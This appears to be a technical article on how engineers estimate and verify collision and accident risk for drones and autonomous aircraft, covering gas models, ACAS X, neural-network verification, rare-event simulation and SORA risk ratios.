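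The formula also requires an assigned track and height from which to measure errors, and relative speeds that stay roughly constant as the aircraft pass. A drone that hovers, climbs and turns around a pylon has no route centre line, and a nearby helicopter has no assigned level 1,000 feet above the drone. P_z and P_y then have no clear definition, and K cannot be based on a typical speed.

Multiplying P_z by P_y is valid only if vertical and sideways errors are independent, and P_z assumes that the two aircraft's height errors are independent. Near the ground, one jammer can disturb the satellite navigation of both the drone and the helicopter. Their positions can also be linked, since a wildfire or a road accident attracts both. If the drone measures height from its take-off point while the helicopter uses air pressure, the difference between their readings can persist throughout the flight.

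A collision risk formula that leaves out attempts to avoid a collision usually overestimates the risk for airliners, because controllers, pilots and collision-avoidance equipment prevent some of the predicted collisions. For a drone, detecting and avoiding other aircraft may be the main protection, so a formula that leaves it out would not represent how the drone operates.

One could try to add these defences as further factors. Brooker (2013), in *Introducing Unmanned Aircraft Systems into a High Reliability ATC System*, expresses collision risk under air traffic control as the rate of initial errors multiplied by the probability that each defence fails and the probability that chance does not keep the aircraft apart. The defences are the controller, a ground-based conflict alert and the airborne collision-avoidance system. He warns that most of these terms are hard to estimate and that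 later terms probably depend on earlier ones.

If each of the three defences independently failed once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million times. But the ground alert and the airborne system may both fail against an aircraft without a transponder. If 1 per cent of conflicting aircraft had no transponder, all three defences would fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. The probabilities also change when the other aircraft manoeuvres in response to the drone, and no fixed factor can represent that.

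### Treating traffic as a gas

Where there are no routes, analysts usually turn to a random-motion or "gas" model. They assume that aircraft are spread evenly through a volume of air and fly in random directions, like molecules. Relative to the other traffic, a drone sweeps out a tube of air each hour, and it collides with any aircraft in that tube:

collisions per flight hour = ρ × (w₁ + w₂) × (h₁ + h₂) × v

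Here ρ is the number of other aircraft per unit of volume, *w* and *h* are the widths and heights of the drone and the other aircraft, and *v* is their average relative speed.

Suppose that a layer of air 200 metres deep contains on average one light aircraft per 10,000 square kilometres. That is one in 2,000 cubic kilometres, so ρ is 0.0005. If the combined width is 12 metres and the combined height three metres, the tube has a cross-section of 36 square metres, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ square kilometres. At a relative speed of 200 kilometres per hour,

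0.0005 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 200 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour.

SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace is 10⁻⁷, so some form of avoidance would have to prevent about 97 per cent of these collisions.

The gas model is useful for a first estimate because the only traffic data it needs are density and average speed. But real traffic bunches together. If drones and light aircraft both spent 90 per cent of their time over the same tenth of the area, they would collide about eight times as often as the model predicts. If the light aircraft all stayed above 150 metres and the drones below 120, the true rate would be close to zero, although the average density in the layer would be the same. The model also assumes that aircraft fly in random directions, which they do not do near an airfield or in a valley. Traffic counts based on transponder signals miss aircraft without transponders.

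Little published work shows how much the choice of model changes the calculated risk. Mitici and Blom (2018), in *Mathematical Models for Air Traffic Conflict and Collision Probability Estimation*, found few comparisons of the mathematics behind collision models, although researchers have proposed several models over the past decades. Comparison is difficult partly because authors use different definitions and assumptions even for the same technique.

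A more basic limitation for autonomous drones is that the gas model does not describe individual encounters. It gives a rate, but an avoidance system's success depends on whether the other aircraft approaches from behind, how early the sensors detect it and whether it turns at the last moment. An engineer can use the model to find that 97 per cent of collisions must be prevented, but needs another method, such as simulations based on recorded encounters, to learn whether a particular drone can prevent that many.

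## Analysing aircraft that react to what they sense

Suppose a drone's camera detects a helicopter two kilometres ahead, but the measured bearing is three degrees off. This error puts the helicopter about 100 metres to one side of its true position, which can make the drone turn right when it should turn left. The turn brings the two aircraft closer together and moves the helicopter to the edge of the picture, where the next measurement may be worse. Each error therefore depends on where earlier errors have taken the drone, whereas Reich's formula multiplies error distributions that stay the same throughout the flight.

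### The loop and its accident probability

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a loop as four steps that repeat throughout the flight:

observation = g(true state, environment)

estimate = h(observation)

action = π(estimate)

next true state = f(true state, action)

The environment includes whatever else affects the picture, such as light and weather. Peper and colleagues treat the control rule π and the physics of motion f as known. They treat the sensor g and the software h that interprets its data as black boxes that engineers know only from examples, since nobody has an equation for how a hazy valley looks to a camera.

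The state has a continuous part, such as positions and speeds, and a discrete part, such as whether the drone is cruising, avoiding traffic or flying home after losing its radio link. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) represents each vehicle as a stochastic hybrid system. It is "hybrid" because it combines these two parts and "stochastic" because chance affects both. With θ for the discrete mode, *x* for the continuous variables and *U* for the set of unsafe states, the accident probability up to time *T* is

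P(accident by T) = P((θₜ, xₜ) is in U at some time t ≤ T).

For collisions, analysts often define *U* as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. According to *ATC Taskload Inherent to the Geometry of Stochastic 4-D Trajectory Flows* (2011), Bakker and Blom generalised Reich's model to this kind of problem.

If *T* covers a single encounter, multiplying the probability of collision by the number of encounters per hour gives the collision rate. A drone that encounters another aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours would meet SORA's target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for uncontrolled airspace if it collided in at most one in 10,000 of those encounters.

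### Why the exact calculation grows so fast

In principle a computer can calculate this probability exactly once an engineer has divided the state into a finite number of cells and time into steps. Let *pₖ(s)* be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is already unsafe, and otherwise

pₖ(s) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s → s′) × pₖ₋₁(s′),

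starting from p₀ = 0 for every safe state. This is the basic calculation in probabilistic model checking.

Two aircraft have 12 variables if each needs three for position and three for velocity. Cutting each variable into 20 steps gives

20¹² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ states.

Storing one eight-byte probability for each state would take 33 petabytes. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need 47 days to advance the calculation by one time step. The grid would also be too coarse: if 20 steps cover six kilometres, each is 300 metres wide, about twice the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Making the grid ten times finer in every dimension would multiply the number of states by 10¹².

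Using only the relative position of the two aircraft removes three variables and leaves about 5 × 10¹¹ states. But a realistic model also needs variables for wind, stored sensor measurements and the other pilot's intentions, and each one multiplies the number of states.

Engineers have four main ways to get an exact answer from a smaller or simpler model:

| Method | Input | Output | Main limit |
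|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | A finite set of states and the probability of each change | The probability of reaching an unsafe state | The number of states |
| Reachability computation | A set of starting states and the rules of motion | A set containing every state the aircraft can reach | The set may grow until it includes unsafe states that the aircraft never reaches |
| Theorem proving | Equations of motion and written assumptions | A proof that can cover unlimited time | Expert labour; usually no probability |
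| Neural-network verification | A network, a range of inputs and a rule for its outputs | A proof or a counterexample | The size of the network; no account of how the aircraft moves |

Model checking works well on small problems. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) models a small drone that searches a laboratory of 4 by 7 by 3 metres for three objects. Its detailed simulation agreed with the bounds that the model checker PRISM calculated from a much simpler model. The laboratory contained no other traffic, and the objects stayed still until the drone picked them up.

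Engineers can also use model checkers without probabilities, to test whether an aircraft's decisions follow rules. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that tested the control logic of an unmanned aircraft against three passages of the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. One passage was the duty to turn right when two aircraft approach head-on. Some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill can do, and nobody yet knows how to express those in formal logic.

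### How ACAS X shrinks the problem

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems whose development the FAA has supported since about 2010. Its versions include ACAS Xa, which replaces TCAS, the system airliners carry now, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft. Both issue advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the designers compute which advisory to give.

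They treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. For vertical advisories they keep five variables: the difference in height, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. That last variable replaces the horizontal positions and speeds, because climbing or descending has little effect on them.

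The designers then assign costs. A collision costs a great deal, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little. The computer starts at the moment when horizontal separation runs out and works backwards:

cost(s) = smallest over all actions a of [cost of a + sum over s′ of P(s → s′ given a) × cost(s′)].

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01. If the risk of collision is 0.5 per cent without an advisory and 0.1 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 without the advisory and 0.011 with it, so the system stays silent. If the risk without an advisory rises to 5 per cent, the system gives the advisory. This behaviour is optimal for the chosen penalties, but by design it accepts some risk to avoid needless alerts, which could lead pilots to distrust the system.

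This simplification makes the calculation feasible. An open-source vertical prototype combines 65 heights, 39 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 41 time values and nine previous advisories, giving about 36 million states, roughly a hundred-millionth of the 4 × 10¹⁵ above.

The simplified model leaves out several features of real encounters. It represents the other aircraft's manoeuvres as random accelerations that average zero, which does not describe a pilot who keeps turning the wrong way. The designers also compute the table as if sensors measured the state exactly. The system accounts for sensor error only in flight, by averaging the table's entries over the states the aircraft might be in. If there are several intruders, ACAS X evaluates each separately and then combines the results.

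### What the proofs established and what they found

A table that is optimal on average can still contain an advisory that leads to a collision. To look for such cases, Jeannin and colleagues described the safe advisories in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving statements about programs that control moving objects. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) presents this logic and KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that implements it.

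*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes a theorem about collision-avoidance advisories. An advisory is safe if following it keeps the aircraft apart at every later moment. If an encounter starts with a safe advisory, and the system changes it only to another safe one, the aircraft never collide. The theorem treats position as continuous and has no time limit, but it depends on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

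The proof applies to any system that gives only safe advisories, but engineers still have to check whether a particular system does so. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that Jeannin and colleagues showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues then used the same safe region to examine neural networks that other researchers had trained to imitate a prototype of the vertical logic.

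Teuber and colleagues considered all encounters with an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below and six to 40 seconds away. If the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", every new advisory the networks could give was safe. After each of the six stronger advisories to climb or descend, the networks could give an unsafe one. The worst of these networks had 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

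The two clean results cover fewer cases than they appear to. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", the output that gives no instruction. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they also found unsafe advice after "do not climb" and "do not descend" in a partial search.

The number of unsafe regions does not measure how often aircraft enter them. One large region of common encounters could be more dangerous than 49,428 tiny ones that no aircraft ever enters. The counterexamples are still good evidence against using these networks unaided, because an intruder in level flight is a realistic case. In another experiment, a network that steered an airship performed very well on average, but the same method showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its input range.

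### Checking the compressed logic

Researchers began using neural networks because the full tables do not fit on aircraft computers. The raw tables for ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Networks are much smaller, but they only approximate the tables.

The usual test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. A verifier could in principle solve a simple linear problem for every combination of these two states, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Practical tools rule out most of them in large groups.

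Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, giving 186 checks. The first verifier took from seconds to days on each check and never finished some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each. Some newer tools calculate the probability that a network breaks a property. In a comparison on these networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) set aside regions smaller than 10⁻⁵, a cut-off too coarse to resolve probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

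A network that satisfied all ten properties could still fly an aircraft into a collision, because a sequence of individually reasonable decisions can lead to one. Each property covers only a single decision, for example by requiring that the network not output "clear of conflict" in a given range of encounters. Teuber and colleagues therefore combined network verification with a proof about motion.

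Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the points for a prototype of the horizontal logic and 97.77 per cent for the vertical one, which leaves about 7,500 and 800,000 corrections. The complete systems take 4.8 and 223 megabytes.

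The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, but a real encounter almost always falls between grid points, and Christensen and colleagues then use the nearest one. Their horizontal grid has 41 bearings, which are nine degrees apart if the spacing is even, so the nearest can be 4.5 degrees off. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of nearly 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. An earlier study verified whole regions between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and with no time left before vertical separation ran out.

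The horizontal prototype also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Even a perfect copy of the table would reproduce any unsafe advisory in the original.

### A taxiing aircraft that steers by camera

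ACAS X receives a few numbers about each intruder, but many autonomous functions start from an image with thousands of pixels. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet feeds a camera picture to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and control software then steers the aircraft. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

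Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely such an aircraft is to leave the taxiway. They sorted its position into five classes and its heading into three. Then they replaced the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of how often the network's estimate fell into each class, based on 11,108 test images. For the heading, the table is:

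| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

With simple rules for steering and motion, this table and a similar one for position form a Markov chain with so few states that PRISM can analyse 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled an automatic check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches patterns seen in earlier errors. It rejects 18 per cent of images, and the system then takes another picture. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, their published probabilities give these risks over the first three steering decisions:

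| Event | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the centreline | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| More than 35 degrees off the correct heading | 1.7% | 0.8% |

These figures come from a crude model of an experimental system, and in that model one uncorrected decision can move the aircraft a whole class sideways. They are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents, and they support the conclusion that the check makes the system safer.

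The calculation treats the network's errors at successive moments as independent. In the model without the check, an aircraft that is right of the centreline and pointing right has a 20 per cent chance of continuing without a turn. It then has a 17 per cent chance of doing so again and leaving the taxiway, which gives a 3.4 per cent probability of both errors. But if low sun caused the first error, the sun will probably still be low at the next decision. If the second error always followed the first, the probability of both would be 20 per cent, nearly six times as high.

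The zero in the table is also uncertain. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of "right", but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities but left out changes of state that never occurred in the data. Even without these, the calculation could not get past a model length of four in two hours, which allows only three steering decisions.

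Other researchers applied reachability computation to a similar taxiing problem, in which a network steers an aircraft moving at five metres per second. If the aircraft is between zero and one metre right of the centreline and points between zero and two degrees to the right, one second later it is between zero and 1.17 metres to the right. The computer repeats this calculation for the whole set of possible positions and headings and checks whether any position is off the runway.

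*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) includes the camera in the analysis by replacing it with a second neural network that generates runway pictures. The generator needs random inputs to vary the pictures. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), each step of the analysis adds two random inputs, so ten steps require 20 inputs besides the aircraft's position and heading. The early work also assumed one steering decision per second, a restriction that *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) addresses. A proof of this kind covers all the pictures that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs and no others, so it leaves out a wet runway or a patch of fresh paint if the generator never produces one.

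### From the model to the world

"No violation in the model" and "below 10⁻⁹ per hour in the world" are different claims, and a proof of the first does not establish the second. The following inequality connects them:

P(accident) ≤ P(accident while the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

A correct theorem makes the first term zero for the accidents it covers. The remaining risk is all in the second term, about which the theorem gives no information. Suppose an intruder manoeuvres more sharply than the theorem allows once in a million flight hours, and one such case in a hundred ends in a collision. Even with a correct proof, the collision rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target.

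A model may omit the event that causes an accident. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. An exhaustive search of a model in which both crews always obey TCAS would not find that sequence of events. Katz and colleagues also report that TCAS performed as intended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington.

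Adding detail to the model only partly helps, because the model soon has too many states to solve. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, conclude that an "exhaustive and exact safety analysis is impossible" for unmanned aircraft because the situations they may meet are too varied. They recommend proving properties of simplified models and then testing whether the simplifications are valid. Ledinot warns that the gap between the models used for safety assessment and those used for engineering is widening.

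Defenders of formal methods can reply that an inaccurate model still gives a valid bound if it is pessimistic, allowing everything the real aircraft might do and more. If the worst behaviour in such a model is safe enough, the real aircraft is too. An analyst of TaxiNet could replace the zero in the table with a range from 0 to 0.14 per cent, do the same for the other entries, and calculate the highest accident probability that any combination of values allows.

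Peper and colleagues use this approach, estimating a range for each probability from data and calculating the worst case. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the chance that the new conditions fall within those ranges. The result is a nested guarantee, for example 95 per cent confidence that the model applies and, if it does, at least a 99 per cent chance of a safe run. If the environment changes, the confidence falls, which is less misleading than repeating the original figure. So far they have tried the method on an artificial route-following task and a standard toy problem in which a car must climb a hill.

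This reply is logically sound and justifies using simplified models, but the difficulty is now in estimating the ranges. With no errors in *n* independent images, the upper end of a 95 per cent range is about 3/*n*, so getting it down to 10⁻⁹ for a single kind of error would take about three billion images. Fewer images would be enough if an accident requires several errors in a row, but the designer would have to show that the errors are independent or measure how strongly they are linked.

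Engineers can also check some assumptions during flight. Teuber and colleagues describe a technique that turns a proof into a monitor, which checks whether the proof allows each of the controller's actions. A similar monitor could detect an intruder that climbs faster than the model permits. The aircraft would then need another way to escape and might have only a few seconds left.

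## Estimating rare accidents by simulation

When a model has too many states to solve exactly, engineers can use the Monte Carlo method, running the model many times with random inputs and counting the accidents. The method works with any model a computer can run, but it needs an enormous number of runs when accidents are rare.

If each of *n* independent runs has a small probability *p* of ending in an accident, the standard error of the estimate, relative to *p*, is about

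1/√(np).

Estimating an accident probability p with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100/p runs, enough to expect a hundred accidents. For p = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, that is 10¹¹ simulated hours. A computer that simulated an hour of flight every second would take about 3,200 years. A thousand such computers would take just over three years, and the engineers would have to repeat the runs whenever they changed the design.

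### Conditioning and importance sampling

Most flight hours contain no close encounter, so simulating them does not test how well a drone avoids other aircraft. With conditioning, the analyst starts every run just before an encounter and multiplies the resulting collision probability by the encounter rate.

If a drone meets another aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, as before, a rate of 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour corresponds to one collision in a million encounters. Estimating this with 10 per cent precision takes 10⁸ runs instead of 10¹¹, and each run lasts about a minute instead of an hour. However, the encounter rate now comes from outside the simulation, and a tenfold error in it causes a tenfold error in the estimated collision rate.

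Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further. The analyst makes dangerous events more common in the simulation than they really are, then gives each accident a weight to correct for this:

weight = original probability of the run's random inputs ÷ their probability in the altered simulation

The estimate is the total weight of the accidents divided by the number of runs. For example, suppose an encounter ends in a collision only if the drone's camera misses the other aircraft and that aircraft also turns towards the drone. If each happens independently once in 1,000 encounters, the collision probability is 10⁻⁶. The analyst raises both probabilities to one half. A quarter of the runs now end in a collision, each with a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, and

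0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

Only 300 runs are needed for a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

The estimate can be too low if the analyst does not know all the ways a collision can happen. If a software fault also causes a collision in one encounter in a million, the 300 runs will almost certainly not include it. The estimate will stay near 10⁻⁶, half the true value, and its calculated error will still be about 10 per cent.

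Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which chooses the altered probabilities by adjusting them over several rounds of simulation. But Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that such searches usually converge on very small regions of the possible inputs and may neglect other important ones, which can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

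### Splitting

Splitting copies the simulation runs that come closest to an accident, without changing the model's probabilities. The analyst first chooses a series of thresholds that a flight must cross on the way to an accident, such as ever smaller distances between two aircraft. The computer starts 10,000 runs and keeps those that cross the first threshold. It copies these until it has 10,000 runs again, then continues each copy from the point of crossing with new random inputs. It repeats this at every later threshold. The estimated accident probability is the product of the fractions of runs that cross each threshold.

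With nine thresholds, the last of which is the accident itself, and one run in ten crossing each, the result is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. The relative variance of each fraction is 0.9 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.0009. If the nine estimates are independent, these variances add up, and the relative error is

√(9 × 0.0009) = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

This takes 90,000 partial runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 × 10¹¹ full ones.

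The method seldom works this well on real problems. Copies share a history, and after several rounds all 10,000 runs may descend from a few originals, so they contain much less information than 10,000 independent flights. If the only randomness is set at the start of a flight, such as a constant altimeter error, every copy repeats its parent's flight.

Thresholds set too far apart also make the estimate less precise. If only one in 1,000 of 10,000 runs crosses a threshold, about ten survive, and that step alone adds a relative error of 32 per cent. Distance can also be a poor measure of danger. Two aircraft flying side by side 300 metres apart may be safer than two approaching head-on at three kilometres, but thresholds based on distance would select the first pair for copying. Finally, a fault that affects one flight in 100,000 may cause most of the accidents. It will probably be absent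 from the first 10,000 runs, and copying those runs cannot introduce it.

### Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁸

Henk Blom of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory and his colleagues applied the interacting particle system, a form of splitting, to "free flight", in which crews rather than controllers keep aircraft apart. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, of Boeing, built on this method. They had found no published estimate below 10⁻¹⁰ for comparable models of people and machines working together.

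The test case is an imaginary airliner that descends between two 3,600-foot peaks with a faulty altimeter. The altitude error, the two components of a steady wind and the time the pilot takes to notice the fault are random but fixed for each flight, while turbulence varies throughout. A search algorithm divides the possible values of the four fixed quantities into 16,700 boxes, with smaller boxes where a crash is more likely. Within each box, the computer runs 1,000 flights and applies splitting, with 14 thresholds from 1,000 feet above the terrain down to zero. It then weights each box's result by the box's probability. Because the search covers the whole range of the fixed quantities, the starting sample always includes rare altimeter errors.

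Romani de Oliveira and Musiak obtained these probabilities of hitting the ground, given the altimeter fault:

| Conditions | Method | Probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | Search alone | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Steady random wind | Search alone | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Steady random wind | Extrapolation from exaggerated inputs | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Steady random wind and light turbulence | Search with splitting | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

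Splitting without the search never reached a crash, even though five attempts with ten million runs each went on for 65 days. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million years to produce a single crash. The results in the last row varied so much that the researchers repeated the whole procedure 32 times, and the top of their confidence interval is still about 24,000 times the bottom. The estimate can still be compared with a target of 10⁻⁹, because the whole interval lies far below it.

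The second and third rows are more worrying because two methods applied to the same model, with about the same number of simulated flights, gave answers twenty orders of magnitude apart. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak did not know why. They preferred their own figure because it is higher and therefore more cautious, which is sensible in a risk assessment but does not show that the figure is correct.

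### Encounter models and risk ratios

Collision-avoidance simulations need realistic encounters, which analysts draw from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another. To build the models used to develop ACAS X, analysts extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. They then fitted two linked sets of probabilities, as Katz and colleagues explain. The first supplies the starting positions and speeds, and the second determines how these change from one moment to the next. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

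When controllers intervene, the model has to generate both flight paths together, because one instruction can affect both aircraft. For aircraft flying by sight, analysts usually generate each path separately and then combine them. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) notes that many models assume aircraft behave independently of air traffic services and of other aircraft nearby. That assumption is reasonable unless the pilot sees the drone and turns. There are too few records of new kinds of aircraft to fit a model, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

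The encounters must also suit the system under test. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger last-moment avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system meant to keep aircraft well apart.

Analysts usually run the same encounters with and without the avoidance system and report the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

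A ratio of 0.1 means that the system reduces near collisions by 90 per cent. The near collisions that still occur are either ones the system failed to prevent or new ones induced by its own manoeuvres. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) counts the two separately, because many induced near collisions may mean that the avoidance logic is creating a hazard.

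Katz and colleagues report that, in simulations, TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about eight if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their pilots respond. These factors correspond to risk ratios (risk with the system divided by risk without it) of roughly 0.125 and 0.016. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, uses a ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X. The study assumes this figure and does not simulate ACAS X, so the figure is not evidence that the system would work that well for air taxis.

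Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, give a much more detailed result for Amazon's MK30 drone. They simulated 10,000 encounters with and without avoidance, using the drone's real control and tracking software and a statistical model of its detection system. The system usually has less than 20 seconds between detecting an aircraft and passing it, and the drone may move at most 30 metres from its planned path. Callari and colleagues counted actual collisions, mostly defined as another aircraft entering a cylinder seven metres high and 14 metres wide around the drone. With the better of two ways to choose the direction of escape, they found:

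| Other aircraft | Collisions without avoidance | Collisions with avoidance | Risk ratio | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 16 | 0.068 | 0.104 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 12 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| All | 980 | 34 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The overall ratio of 0.035 depends heavily on the balloons, which account for more than half of the collisions without avoidance. Leaving them out raises the ratio to 33 ÷ 414, or 0.08. Callari and colleagues did not weight the encounters by how common each type of aircraft is, and they recommend using the separate ratios when the airspace has a different mix of aircraft. The avoidance manoeuvre caused nine of the 34 collisions that still occurred with avoidance.

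The ranking of the two methods also depends on how much room the drone has to manoeuvre. The simpler method steers directly away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to pass. The second accounts for cameras measuring direction more accurately than distance, and in most encounters it sends the drone up or down. With 30 metres available in every direction, the simpler method had a risk ratio of 0.083, and the second method's was lower. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room, the order reversed, with ratios of 0.088 for the simpler method and 0.127 for the second. A risk ratio therefore applies to an avoidance system flown under particular restrictions and against particular traffic.

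### From a ratio to an accident rate

SORA requires a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight to achieve a certain risk ratio, depending on how much crewed traffic it is likely to meet. EASA describes the levels as low, medium and high, and SORA's Annex D attaches the ratios. If avoidance reduces collisions and near collisions in the same proportion, dividing the target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour by the required ratio gives the highest collision rate that the airspace could have without avoidance:

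| Air risk class | Requirement | Maximum risk ratio | Highest rate without avoidance that meets 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Low | 0.66 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| c | Medium | 0.33 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| d | High | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

In controlled airspace, where the target is 10⁻⁹, each figure in the last column would be a hundred times lower.

In the earlier example, the gas model gave 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour without avoidance. A drone that just met SORA's strictest ratio would still have 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, more than three times the target. If the airspace had a thousandth of the traffic, the drone would meet the target without an avoidance system.

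EASA assigns the air risk class from features such as altitude, nearby airports and whether controllers manage the airspace. It calls the class a "qualitative classification" of the encounter rate and accepts that the actual risk in a given place could be very different. An operator can therefore satisfy the required ratio without anyone calculating the collision rate. This makes the rule workable where traffic data are poor, but the claim that the operation meets 10⁻⁷ then depends on whether the class fits the local traffic.

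Mid-air collision rates for crewed aircraft can differ greatly between airspaces. Katz and colleagues put the rate at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners worldwide and one per four million for US general aviation. If every light aircraft had a system with a risk ratio of 0.125, the general aviation rate would fall to about one per 32 million hours, still twenty times the airliners' rate.

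### Searching for failures

Engineers also use simulation to find how a system can fail, rather than how often. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the random parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and another pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a reward for bringing the aircraft close to a collision, and the reward is larger if the events leading there are likely. Over many attempts, it learns to produce the most probable failures it can find. Researchers applied the technique early on to aircraft collision avoidance and have since extended it to flight management systems and self-driving cars.

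If 200 of 1,000 such searches end in a collision, this does not mean that 20 per cent of encounters do, because the algorithm is designed to cause collisions. The probability of a single failure it finds is also a poor estimate of the total probability of collision. A sequence of events with a probability of 10⁻¹² may be the only way to collide, or it may be one of a million equally likely ways, which together would have a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some among the sequences it did not try.

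A search is still often more useful to a designer than an estimate, because it produces a specific encounter to study and a fault to correct. Its results can also help in choosing which events to make more common when estimating by importance sampling. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak's method both searches and estimates, but it can calculate a probability only because it also tracks how likely each box of inputs is.

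### Automatic landing as a precedent

Regulators already accept simulated probabilities for one safety-critical manoeuvre, automatic landing, which airliners have performed with passengers since the 1960s. Manufacturers cannot make millions of test landings to show where the wheels will touch down, so they rely on simulation. European rules allow the outer wheels to land more than 21 metres from the runway centreline no more than about once in a million landings on average. The same limit applies to touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. If one condition, such as the wind, is at its worst permitted value, the limit is once in 100,000 landings.

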